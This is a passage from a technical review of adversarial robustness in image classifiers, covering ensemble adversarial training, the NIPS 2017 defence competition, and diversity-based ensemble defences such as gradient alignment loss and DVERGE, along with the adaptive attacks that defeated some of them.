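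*Fast is better than free* attributes the improvement to more varied training examples. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this, arguing that a random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, since a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. The second explanation fits better with the collapse returning at larger budgets despite the random start.

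The problem persists in Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, where a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM fell from 45% to 0.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD in one pass through the data, while still resisting FGSM. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but robustness fell by 69–77%. On this account, the network drifts into the non-robust region because the loss does not penalize the move, even though the move does little to reduce the loss. Resetting the parameters to their running average prevented the collapse in a modified one-step method, but not in plain FGSM training.

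### Taking the attack from another model

Tramèr and colleagues considered three ways to avoid the degenerate minimum. The first was to use a many-step attack such as PGD, which is harder for the classifier to weaken but required a lot of computation at ImageNet scale. The second was to train a neural network as the attacker, as in a GAN. They expected this to need careful tuning because either the attacker or the classifier might overpower the other, which would lead to similar degenerate solutions. They chose the third option, computing attacks on networks that had already finished training. Changes to the classifier cannot weaken these attacks, so the classifier can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

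For each training batch, the algorithm randomly picked either the network in training or one of the frozen networks as the source of attacks. It used that source's gradient to perturb half of the images with the one-step least-likely-class attack and left the other half clean. It then updated the parameters of the network in training on the whole batch, using the true labels for all images. Each of 50 machines processed 16 images at a time.

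A frozen network's gradient on a given image never changes, so computing all these gradients in advance lets the method use less computation per batch than standard adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues did not do this and had to use small batches to fit every network into memory. Their Inception v3 models needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the standard adversarially trained one. They attributed the slower training to the smaller batches and harder examples.

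*Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* (2017) trained two versions of Inception v3. The first used attacks from two frozen networks, an ordinary Inception v3 and a ResNet, and the second also used attacks from a frozen Inception ResNet v2. Later papers call these models "ens3" and "ens4", counting the network in training as one of the sources. Each model is a single classifier, but *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), a paper on transfer attacks, describes them as ensembles of three and four networks. The 2017 paper also trained an Inception ResNet v2 using attacks from two frozen networks.

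For the transfer test, the attacker used three networks that were not used in training, both individually and as an ensemble. Applying five attack methods to each of these four surrogates gave 20 attacks. The table shows top-1 error (the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is wrong) at a budget of 16. The last column gives the error under the most successful of the 20 attacks.

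| Model | Clean images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Standard one-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Standard one-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
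| Two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Some of this error occurs without any attack, because the networks also misclassify clean images. The worst transfer attack raised error above the clean rate by 18.8 percentage points for the standard adversarially trained Inception v3 and by 9.2 points for the version trained with three frozen models. Using frozen models raised clean error by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and by 0.6 points for Inception ResNet v2.

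The new models were still vulnerable to white-box attacks. They did worse than the standard adversarially trained models against one-step white-box attacks because they had been trained on fewer of them. Under many-step and random-step white-box attacks, the two kinds of model had similar error. Tramèr and colleagues argued that such attacks matter to an attacker without access to the model only if they transfer, and at the time they transferred poorly.

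### Decoupling or variety

The method decouples some of the attacks from the network in training and also makes the attacks more varied. Comparing the two versions of Inception v3 helps to separate these effects, because both were trained with decoupled attacks but only one used a third frozen model as a source. Adding that model lowered the worst transfer error by only 0.6 points, while the one-step white-box error rose by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from decoupling and that variety brought only a marginal improvement.

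Measurements of gradient masking support this. On the standard adversarially trained Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 7% of the many-step loss. It reached 13% when the model was trained on attacks from two frozen models and 18% with three, close to the 19% for an undefended network. Two gradient steps also beat the random-step attack again, as expected when gradients are informative.

The MNIST experiments are a cleaner test because some networks trained with only one frozen model of the same architecture, which adds little variety. The table gives the worst error over 12 transfer attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for three of the four architectures.

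| Architecture | Standard adversarial training | One frozen model | Three frozen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| C (convolutional) | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D (fully connected) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

For A and C, a single frozen model brought most of the improvement. D did worse with one frozen model and improved only with three. This may be because D behaves almost like a linear model, which makes its gradient hard to distort. After standard adversarial training, the one-step attack still reached 16% of the many-step loss on D, compared with 0% on A and C. Decoupling therefore had less to fix in D, and any benefit would have to come mainly from variety.

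The fourth architecture, B, randomly drops part of each input image during training. This alone prevented most of the masking, and frozen models then added little. The conclusion about decoupling therefore applies to networks whose own attacks have become uninformative. Variety may still matter for an ensemble trained on strong many-step attacks, where masking is less of a problem.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

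Later in 2017, Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, that tested defences against attacks from independent teams. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16, and tested every defence on the resulting images. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. After the competition, the organisers also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

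The Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on attacks from frozen models won the first development round with 95.3%, ahead of 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were easy, and the model scored 97.9% on them without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, so competitors could attack it directly and build their own defences on it. The final round ended as follows.

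| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network in front of four classifiers | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released model | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filter, then several adversarially trained models | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Random perturbation, then the released model | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

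The released model's 1.9% is mainly a white-box result. The winning attack team, for example, included the model among the eight networks it attacked together. The fourth-place attack was a neural network trained to produce perturbations against eight classifiers, three of them from Tramèr and colleagues.

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that defences using their method did better against the worst attack than the winner did. But the winner used the method too, since two of its four classifiers came from ensemble adversarial training, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The released model did far worse on its own than with random processing applied to its inputs, so the 53.6% depended heavily on the randomness. The attackers did not know about the processing and could not tailor their attacks to it.

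A test by the second-placed attack team is a better measure of resistance to transfer. The team attacked seven networks together, including the released Inception ResNet v2, and held out the two Inception v3 models as targets. At a budget of 16, the attack fooled these two models 62.8% and 58.1% of the time, compared with 91.7% for an undefended Inception v4, also held out. The defence still helped, but the error was far above the 34.0% and 33.4% that Tramèr and colleagues had measured. The comparison is rough because the team used only images that an ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly, and its surrogates included close relatives of the targets.

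### A guarantee against similar attackers

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect protection against unseen attacks, drawn from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on data from some sources and then applied to data from another. Here the training sources are images attacked through the frozen models, and the new data are images from a future attacker. Informally, a model that resists the attacks in training will also have limited error under a future attack, if that attack is not much stronger on average than those in training.

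Let $\mathcal{A}_1,\dots,\mathcal{A}_k$ be the distributions of attacked images in training and $\mathcal{A}^*$ that of the future attacker. For a network $h$, let $\hat R(h)$ be its average loss on $N$ training images and $R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)$ its expected loss under the future attack. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every network $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible networks satisfies

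$$\big|\hat R(h) - R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc} \;+\; 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right).$$

The term $R_N(\mathcal{H})$ measures how easily the networks in the class can fit random labels. It and the last term shrink as the training set grows. The first term does not. It is the average of $d_1,\dots,d_k$, one value for each training attack, where

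$$d_i = \sup_{g,\,h\,\in\,\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[g=h]-\Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}[g=h]\Big|.$$

This discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks, between how often the two networks give the same answer under the training attacks and how often they do under the future attack. Suppose that two networks agree on 95% of images under every training attack but on only 40% under a new attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.55, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the guarantee has little value. The formal condition therefore requires the future attack to be *similar* to the training attacks, which is stricter than requiring it to be no stronger than they are.

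The theorem cannot certify a particular model, because nobody can compute the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet. The bound is also very loose for large neural networks, which are so flexible that some pair of them will probably agree on nearly all the training attacks and disagree on many new ones. Tramèr and colleagues assessed robustness on ImageNet with experiments.

Later attacks violated the condition by a wide margin. *Skip Connections Matter* tested the three ImageNet models with two attacks made on the same three surrogates, at the same budget of 16. Ordinary PGD fooled the models 37.6%, 32.7% and 23.5% of the time, while the stronger attack fooled them 87.7%, 85.1% and 77.8% of the time. The stronger attack drew more of its gradient from skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a network's layers, and made its perturbations less sensitive to small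 shifts of the image. In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues added this result to their paper, noting that the attack cut their best model's accuracy to 22%.

Training on attacks from frozen models still gives some protection against newer attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), adversarial examples made on a single ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary Inception v3 88.8% of the time and the two versions trained this way 75.2% and 72.6% of the time.

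The 2020 addition also described adversarial training with many-step attacks, by then feasible on ImageNet, as the best available defence against both white-box and black-box attackers. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a defence designed for attackers who use publicly available models as surrogates, has since done better against transfer attacks. Under the strongest transfer attack tested on ImageNet, it kept 62% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model.

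## Rewarding different outputs, and the attacks that defeated it, 2017 to 2020

Training on attacks from frozen models uses no diversity term. Between 2017 and 2019, two groups instead trained all the members of an ensemble together and rewarded them for giving different outputs, without attacking them during training. This kept the compute needed for training low, but the loss did not measure whether members that differed on ordinary images would still differ on attacked ones.

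### Disagreement on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, wanted the members to agree on normal images and disagree on everything else, so that disagreement could serve as an alarm. Their loss for an image $x$ with true label $y$ is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_i^{\,y}(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} f_i(\tilde x)\cdot f_j(\tilde x).$$

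Here $f_i(x)$ is member $i$'s list of probabilities for the labels, $f_i^{\,y}(x)$ is its probability for the true label, and $\tilde x$ is the image with a little random noise added to every pixel. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on clean images. The second is the members' average agreement on noisy images, measured by the dot product of their outputs. Two members that both give cat 90% and dog 10% have a dot product of 0.82. If one of them instead gives cat 10% and dog 90%, the dot product falls to 0.18.

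The penalty ignores the true label. An image of a cat with slight noise added still shows a cat, so the loss penalizes members for agreeing on the right answer. Bagnall and colleagues admitted that this seems counterintuitive, but they wanted the members' decision boundaries to differ just outside the training data.

To detect attacks, each member ranks the labels, starting from 0 for the most likely. The ensemble adds up each label's ranks and uses the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. If all five members rank cat first, the lowest total is 0. If two rank it second instead, the lowest total is 2. The ensemble flags an image when the lowest total exceeds a threshold, which was 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10.

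The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for attackers with full access to the ensemble. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of all images that received a wrong label without being flagged. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for small changes to an image that alter its label.

| Input | Flagged | Wrong and not flagged |
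|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.6% | 15% |
| Harmless random noise | 39.2% | 10% |
| FGSM | 99.8% | under 1% |
| BIM | 48.8% | 50% |
| DeepFool | 42.6% | 35% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 68.1% | 30% |
| BIM against both loss terms | 27.1% | 49% |

The detector caught nearly every one-step attack, but half of the BIM images got past it with a wrong label. It also raised false alarms on 39.2% of images with harmless noise, and on 30.4% in the MNIST test.

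The last row comes from an attack that raised both the members' classification loss and their agreement. It avoided detection more often than plain BIM but caused fewer errors, with accuracy at 26.4% instead of 8.0%, so the attacker gained nothing overall by taking the detector into account. An attacker who knew the training data but not the ensemble's parameters did almost as well: about 47% of images were misclassified and not flagged.

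Ensemble members can learn to disagree on images with random noise without learning to disagree on attacked images, because random noise affects a model much less than an attack does. In a linear model, an attack's small changes to $n$ pixel values add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the attack has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attack has about 55 times the effect.

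Earlier in 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) had defeated another detector based on disagreement. The detector combined a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. The attack chose a wrong label and altered the image to lower the total loss for that label across the general classifier and every specialist that could return it. It succeeded on every image tested, making all the relevant classifiers agree on the wrong label. The changes were on average 81% larger, in Euclidean length, than those needed to fool a single network, but the paper still described them as small.

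### Spreading the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting, which trains ensemble members to differ only in the probabilities they give to the wrong labels, called the non-maximal predictions. Older work on ensembles had encouraged members to make different errors, on the assumption that each member was a weak classifier. Deep networks make few errors on their training data, so making their errors more diverse would make them less accurate. An attack has to push a member towards a wrong label, so Pang and colleagues expected members to be harder to fool together if their most probable wrong labels differed.

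The method removes the true label's probability from each member's output and scales the remaining list to length 1. If $M$ is the matrix whose columns are these scaled lists, the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^{\top}M).$$

This is the squared volume of the box that the columns span. It is 0 when two members spread their wrong-label probability in the same proportions, and 1 when all columns are perpendicular. Because probabilities are never negative, two columns are perpendicular only if the members put their wrong-label probability on entirely different labels.

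Suppose two members classify a picture of a cat, choosing between cat, dog, fox and frog. The first gives these labels probabilities of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the second gives them 70%, 10%, 20% and 0%. Leaving out the probability for cat gives the lists $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0)$, each of length $\sqrt{0.05}$. Scaling both lists to length 1 gives a dot product of $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$, so the diversity is $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$. The table compares this case with two others.

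| First member | Second member | Diversity | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10, 0 | 70, 10, 20, 0 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 70, 30, 0, 0 | 70, 0, 15, 15 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 97, 2, 1, 0 | 97, 1, 2, 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The third row has the same diversity as the first, although the members have almost no probability left on the wrong labels. Scaling removes any information about how much there is. Pang and colleagues proved that, with the volume term alone, the members therefore minimise the loss by giving the true label 100%, whatever the term's weight. To prevent this, they added the Shannon entropy $\mathcal H$ of the ensemble's average output $\bar f$, which is high when probability is spread over many labels. The full loss is

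$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f_k(x),y) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\bar f(x)\big) \;-\; \beta\log \mathrm{ED},$$

where $K$ is the number of members.

The entropy term determines how much probability goes to the wrong labels, and the volume term determines how the members divide it. With $L$ classes and only the entropy term, every member gives the true label the same probability $p$ at the optimum, where

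$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\log\frac{p\,(L-1)}{1-p}.$$

On average, the ensemble spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other labels. This resembles label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. For three members, ten classes and $\alpha = 2$, the values Pang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the formula gives $p \approx 0.59$.

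When the volume term is added and the wrong labels divide evenly among the members, each member spreads its leftover probability over a separate set of wrong labels. With these settings, each would give about 14% to each of three wrong labels and nothing to the other six. The division can change from image to image, which is why the method is called adaptive. For one image of a dog, a network might put its leftover probability on car, frog and ship, and for another image of a dog, on plane, truck and cat.

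Pang and colleagues also considered a more obvious measure of diversity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' full outputs. They rejected it because it includes the true label's probability, so the reward for diversity could outweigh the classification loss and lead members to wrong answers.

Adding a third member shows how the method could protect an ensemble. Suppose an attack cuts the probability of cat to 30% in all three members, and the other 70% goes to dog in the first, fox in the second and frog in the third. Every member is now wrong, but their average gives cat 30% and dog, fox and frog about 23% each, so the ensemble is still right. This works only if the members favour different wrong labels on the attacked image, and the loss encourages that only on clean images. An attacker who can see all three members can also push them all towards dog.

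### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the individual members' error rates rose from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. The extra computation lengthened training by about 10%.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks. Attack budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale, a third of the usual budget.

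| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| BIM, 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, strongest setting | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

Most of the improvement under FGSM, BIM and PGD came from the entropy term. Under PGD at 0.01 it added 19.8 percentage points, while the volume term, which directly rewards different outputs, added only another 5.2. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the entropy term also increases diversity indirectly, because it leaves the members some probability to spread over the wrong labels.

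The gains were also smaller in other settings. On CIFAR-100, diversity training raised accuracy under PGD at 0.01 only from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attributed this to the dataset's 100 classes, which leave very little probability for each wrong label. With five members on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 44.2%. Compared with three members, the ordinary ensemble gained 14 points, while the diverse ensemble lost about four.

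To measure transfer between members, Pang and colleagues crafted attacks on each member and tried them on the other two. They used PGD and a variant with momentum, at a budget of 0.05. They reported that the diversity terms made these attacks much less likely to transfer, whether the attacker needed a particular wrong label or just any wrong label.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues attacked this ensemble as one of thirteen defences in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks. They expected standard attacks to work because nothing in its loss seemed likely to cause gradient masking. They found it odd that, in the published results, the ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained one, although it had never trained on an attack. However, they compared the diverse ensemble's 30.4% under PGD with the adversarially trained ensemble's 27.8% under BIM, both at a budget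 of 0.02. Under the same attack, the diverse ensemble was ahead for BIM (31.0% to 27.8%) and behind for PGD (30.4% to 32.8%). It was still surprising that the two were close.

BIM also did more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. The step size may explain this. The original tests used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an attack could move a pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. That is just enough for BIM, which starts from the original image, to reach the edge of the permitted range. PGD starts from a random point in that range and may need to move a pixel by up to $2\varepsilon$ to reach the far edge.

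Tramèr and colleagues took the released CIFAR-10 ensemble and evaluation code, kept the budget at 0.01, and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

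Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference. The boundary attack, by Brendel and Bethge, instead starts from an image that the ensemble already gets wrong, here one made by PGD with a much larger budget of 0.15. It then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image until the change is as small as possible.

The original attacks had stopped too early. Changing one number in the attack removed 22 of the 48 points, and running more steps removed another 16. The original evaluation included many attacks, but BIM, PGD and the momentum variant are so similar that when one fails, the others are likely to fail too.

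The final figure of 0% rules out any useful white-box robustness at this budget. It does not measure transfer, because the attacker had all the parameters and could attack the members' average output directly. An ensemble could fail this test completely and still resist attacks crafted on a single member or a surrogate.

### Other ways to make members differ

Tramèr and colleagues broke two more ensembles in the same study. The first was by Verma and Swami, who split the ten classes into two groups at random for each member and trained that member to tell the two groups apart. Every class therefore had its own pattern of answers across the members. The ensemble returned the class whose pattern was closest to the members' outputs, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message despite a few wrong bits.

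The defence's published accuracy was nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, a clear sign of gradient masking, since an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same plain grey. The cause was a numerically unstable chain of functions after the members' outputs. Removing it and changing the attacker's loss reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

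The other ensemble, EMPIR (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020), combined networks with different numerical precision. One member stored its numbers in the usual 32 bits, while two others used only 2 or 4 bits, and the ensemble took a majority vote. Earlier studies had found low-precision networks harder to attack but less accurate on clean images. Sen and colleagues hoped to combine their robustness with the accuracy of the full-precision network. They used no diversity term and relied on different precisions and random starting weights to make the members differ.

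On CIFAR-10, EMPIR kept 48.5% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 13.4% for a single full-precision network. Under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1, EMPIR kept only 13.6% and the single network 10.7%. Sen and colleagues had attacked the vote by averaging the gradients of the members that chose the winning label. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities of all three members and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget Sen and colleagues had used for PGD. The simple average worked even though Tramèr and colleagues had expected to need a better loss, because fooling two of the three members is enough to win the vote.

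They concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak", as He and colleagues had found in 2017. Besides the specialists, He and colleagues had combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples, flagging an image if any one of the detectors did. Fooling a CIFAR-10 classifier and all three detectors required a change to the image only about 60% larger than fooling the classifier alone. Attacks made on one detector often fooled the others.

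Pang and colleagues had already given the best reply to this criticism in their 2019 paper, which is that the members need not be weak. Their loss terms can be added to adversarial training, and in their tests the combination was more accurate under attack than adversarial training alone. However, those tests used the same ten-step attacks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues found that some of the other defences they examined were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone. Later papers still refer to Pang and colleagues' method. *Two is Better than One* (2025) restates its loss, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) cites it as an example of promoting diverse outputs.

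### Different outputs, shared weaknesses

Adaptive diversity promoting also did poorly at preventing transfer between members, which is a fairer test of its original purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, used the method to train three ResNet-20 networks and attacked each one with 50-step PGD from five random starts. At a budget of 0.03, between 60% and 70% of the successful attacks on one member also fooled another. This is compatible with the reduction that Pang and colleagues reported, but most attacks still transferred. Yang and colleagues concluded that diversity in outputs does not correspond well to diversity in weaknesses.

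The training loss allows this mismatch because its volume term excludes the probability of the true label. An attacker who wants any wrong answer usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on that probability. Two members could therefore give the true label the same probability on every possible image and still score the maximum diversity by dividing the rest differently among the wrong labels. Their cross-entropy gradients would be identical, so a perturbation that lowered one member's probability for the true label would lower the other's equally.

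Leaving out the true label protected accuracy on clean images, but it also excluded the quantity that such attacks target. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) instead penalised similarity between the members' loss gradients.

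## Separating gradients and weaknesses, 2019 to 2025

Kariyappa and Qureshi moved the diversity term from the members' outputs to their loss gradients because most attacks follow these gradients, and a single step can harm every member whose gradient points the same way. The angle between two gradients is differentiable and quick to compute, while earlier measures of how many harmful directions a model has were either too slow for training or impossible to differentiate.

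### What perpendicular gradients cost an attacker

Suppose $K$ members have loss gradients $g_1,\dots,g_K$ of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and an attacker may make any change $\delta$ of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, member $i$'s loss rises by $g_i\cdot\delta$. These rises are the components of $\delta$ along perpendicular directions, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}(g_i\cdot\delta)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \min_i\; g_i\cdot\delta \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt K}.$$

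The attacker reaches this limit by stepping along the sum of the gradients. If all the gradients were aligned, the same budget would raise every loss by $\varepsilon$.

Now take two members, each of which gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by 0.8.

| Budget | Rise in each loss, aligned gradients | Rise in each loss, perpendicular gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, both fooled | 0.707, neither fooled |
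| 1.2 | 1.2, both fooled | 0.849, both fooled |

With a budget of 1, the attacker can still fool either member alone by following its gradient, but perpendicular gradients raise the budget needed to fool both from 0.8 to about 1.13. The benefit grows slowly with the size of the ensemble because, under majority voting, the attacker has to fool only a majority of the members. An ensemble of three members with perpendicular gradients also takes a budget of about 1.13 to fool, since the attacker needs to fool only two of them. Doubling the required budget from 0.8 to 1.6 takes seven members, of which the attacker must fool four.

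This calculation holds only to first order. A gradient describes the loss at a single point. On a curved loss surface, the members' gradients may align a short distance away, where a many-step attack can follow them.

It also assumes a limit on Euclidean length, whereas most tests of these methods limit the largest change to any one pixel. For example, two members' gradients on a two-pixel image could be $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, which are perpendicular. FGSM on the first member raises both pixels by $\varepsilon$, which raises the second member's loss by $(-1+3)\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$. That is half of the $4\varepsilon$ that an attack on the second member itself would achieve, so the attack partly transfers despite the perpendicular gradients.

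### Gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they are aligned, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. They wanted to reduce the largest cosine between any two members. Gradient descent is slow to minimise a maximum, so they used a smooth approximation, the gradient alignment loss:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(g_i,g_j)\big).$$

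Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{GAL}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The method adds noisy copies of the images during training so that the members' gradients differ around each image as well as at it, but it doesn't attack the members.

ReLU, the usual activation function, outputs zero for every negative input. This leaves many zeros in the gradients, and the diversity term cannot train on products of zeros. So Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

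They tested the method only against transfer attacks. The attacker knew the training data and the architecture, and crafted attacks on a separately trained ensemble of the same size. The table shows results for five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, against the strongest of five attacks at each budget. Budgets here and below are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Clean images | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
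|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| FGSM attacks from a frozen model | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Training with the diversity term did much better than ordinary training, but training on attacks from a frozen model did better still on every measure. Combining the two made the ensemble most robust, so separating the gradients added robustness beyond what the frozen model's attacks gave.

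When Yang and colleagues trained three networks with the term, more than 80% of the successful attacks on one member still fooled a second. The smooth approximation may be part of the reason. Suppose two of three members have identical gradients and the third has the opposite one. The largest cosine is then 1, the worst possible value, but GAL is 1.24, only slightly above the 1.10 it gives when all three gradients are perpendicular. Two members can therefore keep nearly identical gradients while adding little to the training loss.

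### DVERGE: learning from the other members' weaknesses

Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, uses the result of a complete attack instead of the gradient at a single point. It builds on the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people don't recognise and small changes can alter. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so they share weaknesses.

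To expose a weakness of member $j$, DVERGE takes a source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and an unrelated target image $x$. It then changes the source image slightly so that one layer of the member responds to it as it would to the target:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{z}\; \big\|f_j^{h}(z)-f_j^{h}(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $f_j^h$ is the output of layer $h$ of member $j$. If the source is a ship and the target is a cat, the result still looks like a ship to a person, but member $j$ will probably label it a cat. Yang and colleagues call this feature distillation, which is an adversarial attack that works on an internal layer.

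They defined the diversity of two members as the average loss that each has on the other's distilled images when the label is the target's. In the example, diversity is high when the second member finds "cat" very unlikely for the altered ship. This quantity has no upper limit, so maximising it directly could make training diverge. DVERGE instead trains each member to give the source's label to images distilled from all the others:

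$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big).$$

The other members therefore learn to classify the altered ship as a ship, while member $j$ does not train on that image. This is the main difference from adversarial training, which is meant to remove each network's own weaknesses. DVERGE lets every member keep some non-robust features if the others rely on different ones, so it loses less accuracy on clean images. It also differs from training on attacks from frozen models because all the members keep learning, so their distilled images keep changing too.

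The algorithm starts with networks already trained to classify clean images. In each pass through the data, it picks a layer at random. For each batch, every member produces its distilled images with ten steps of PGD with momentum, and then each member trains for one step on the others' images. Training three ResNet-20 networks this way took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training, 7.5 for gradient alignment loss and 11.5 for adversarial training.

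### How well DVERGE held up

In three-member ensembles, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another at a budget of 0.03. Yang and colleagues then tested whole ensembles against transfer and white-box attacks. For the transfer test, they made 30 attacked versions of each image using ordinary ensembles as surrogates, and counted the image as correct only if the defence classified all 30 correctly. The table shows the accuracy of five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10.

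| Training | Clean images | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 93.2% | 0% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 91.1% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 83.4% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 42.2% |

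DVERGE was clearly the best of the three diversity methods. Its robustness to transfer attacks rose from 51.0% with three members to 65.0% with eight, while that of gradient alignment loss fell from 39.8% to 21.7%. Adversarial training against attacks on the whole ensemble was much more robust but lost 13 points of clean accuracy. Adding DVERGE to it recovered some of that accuracy and slightly improved robustness to transfer attacks, but reduced robustness to white-box attacks at the larger budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, which robust features and diverse non-robust features must share.

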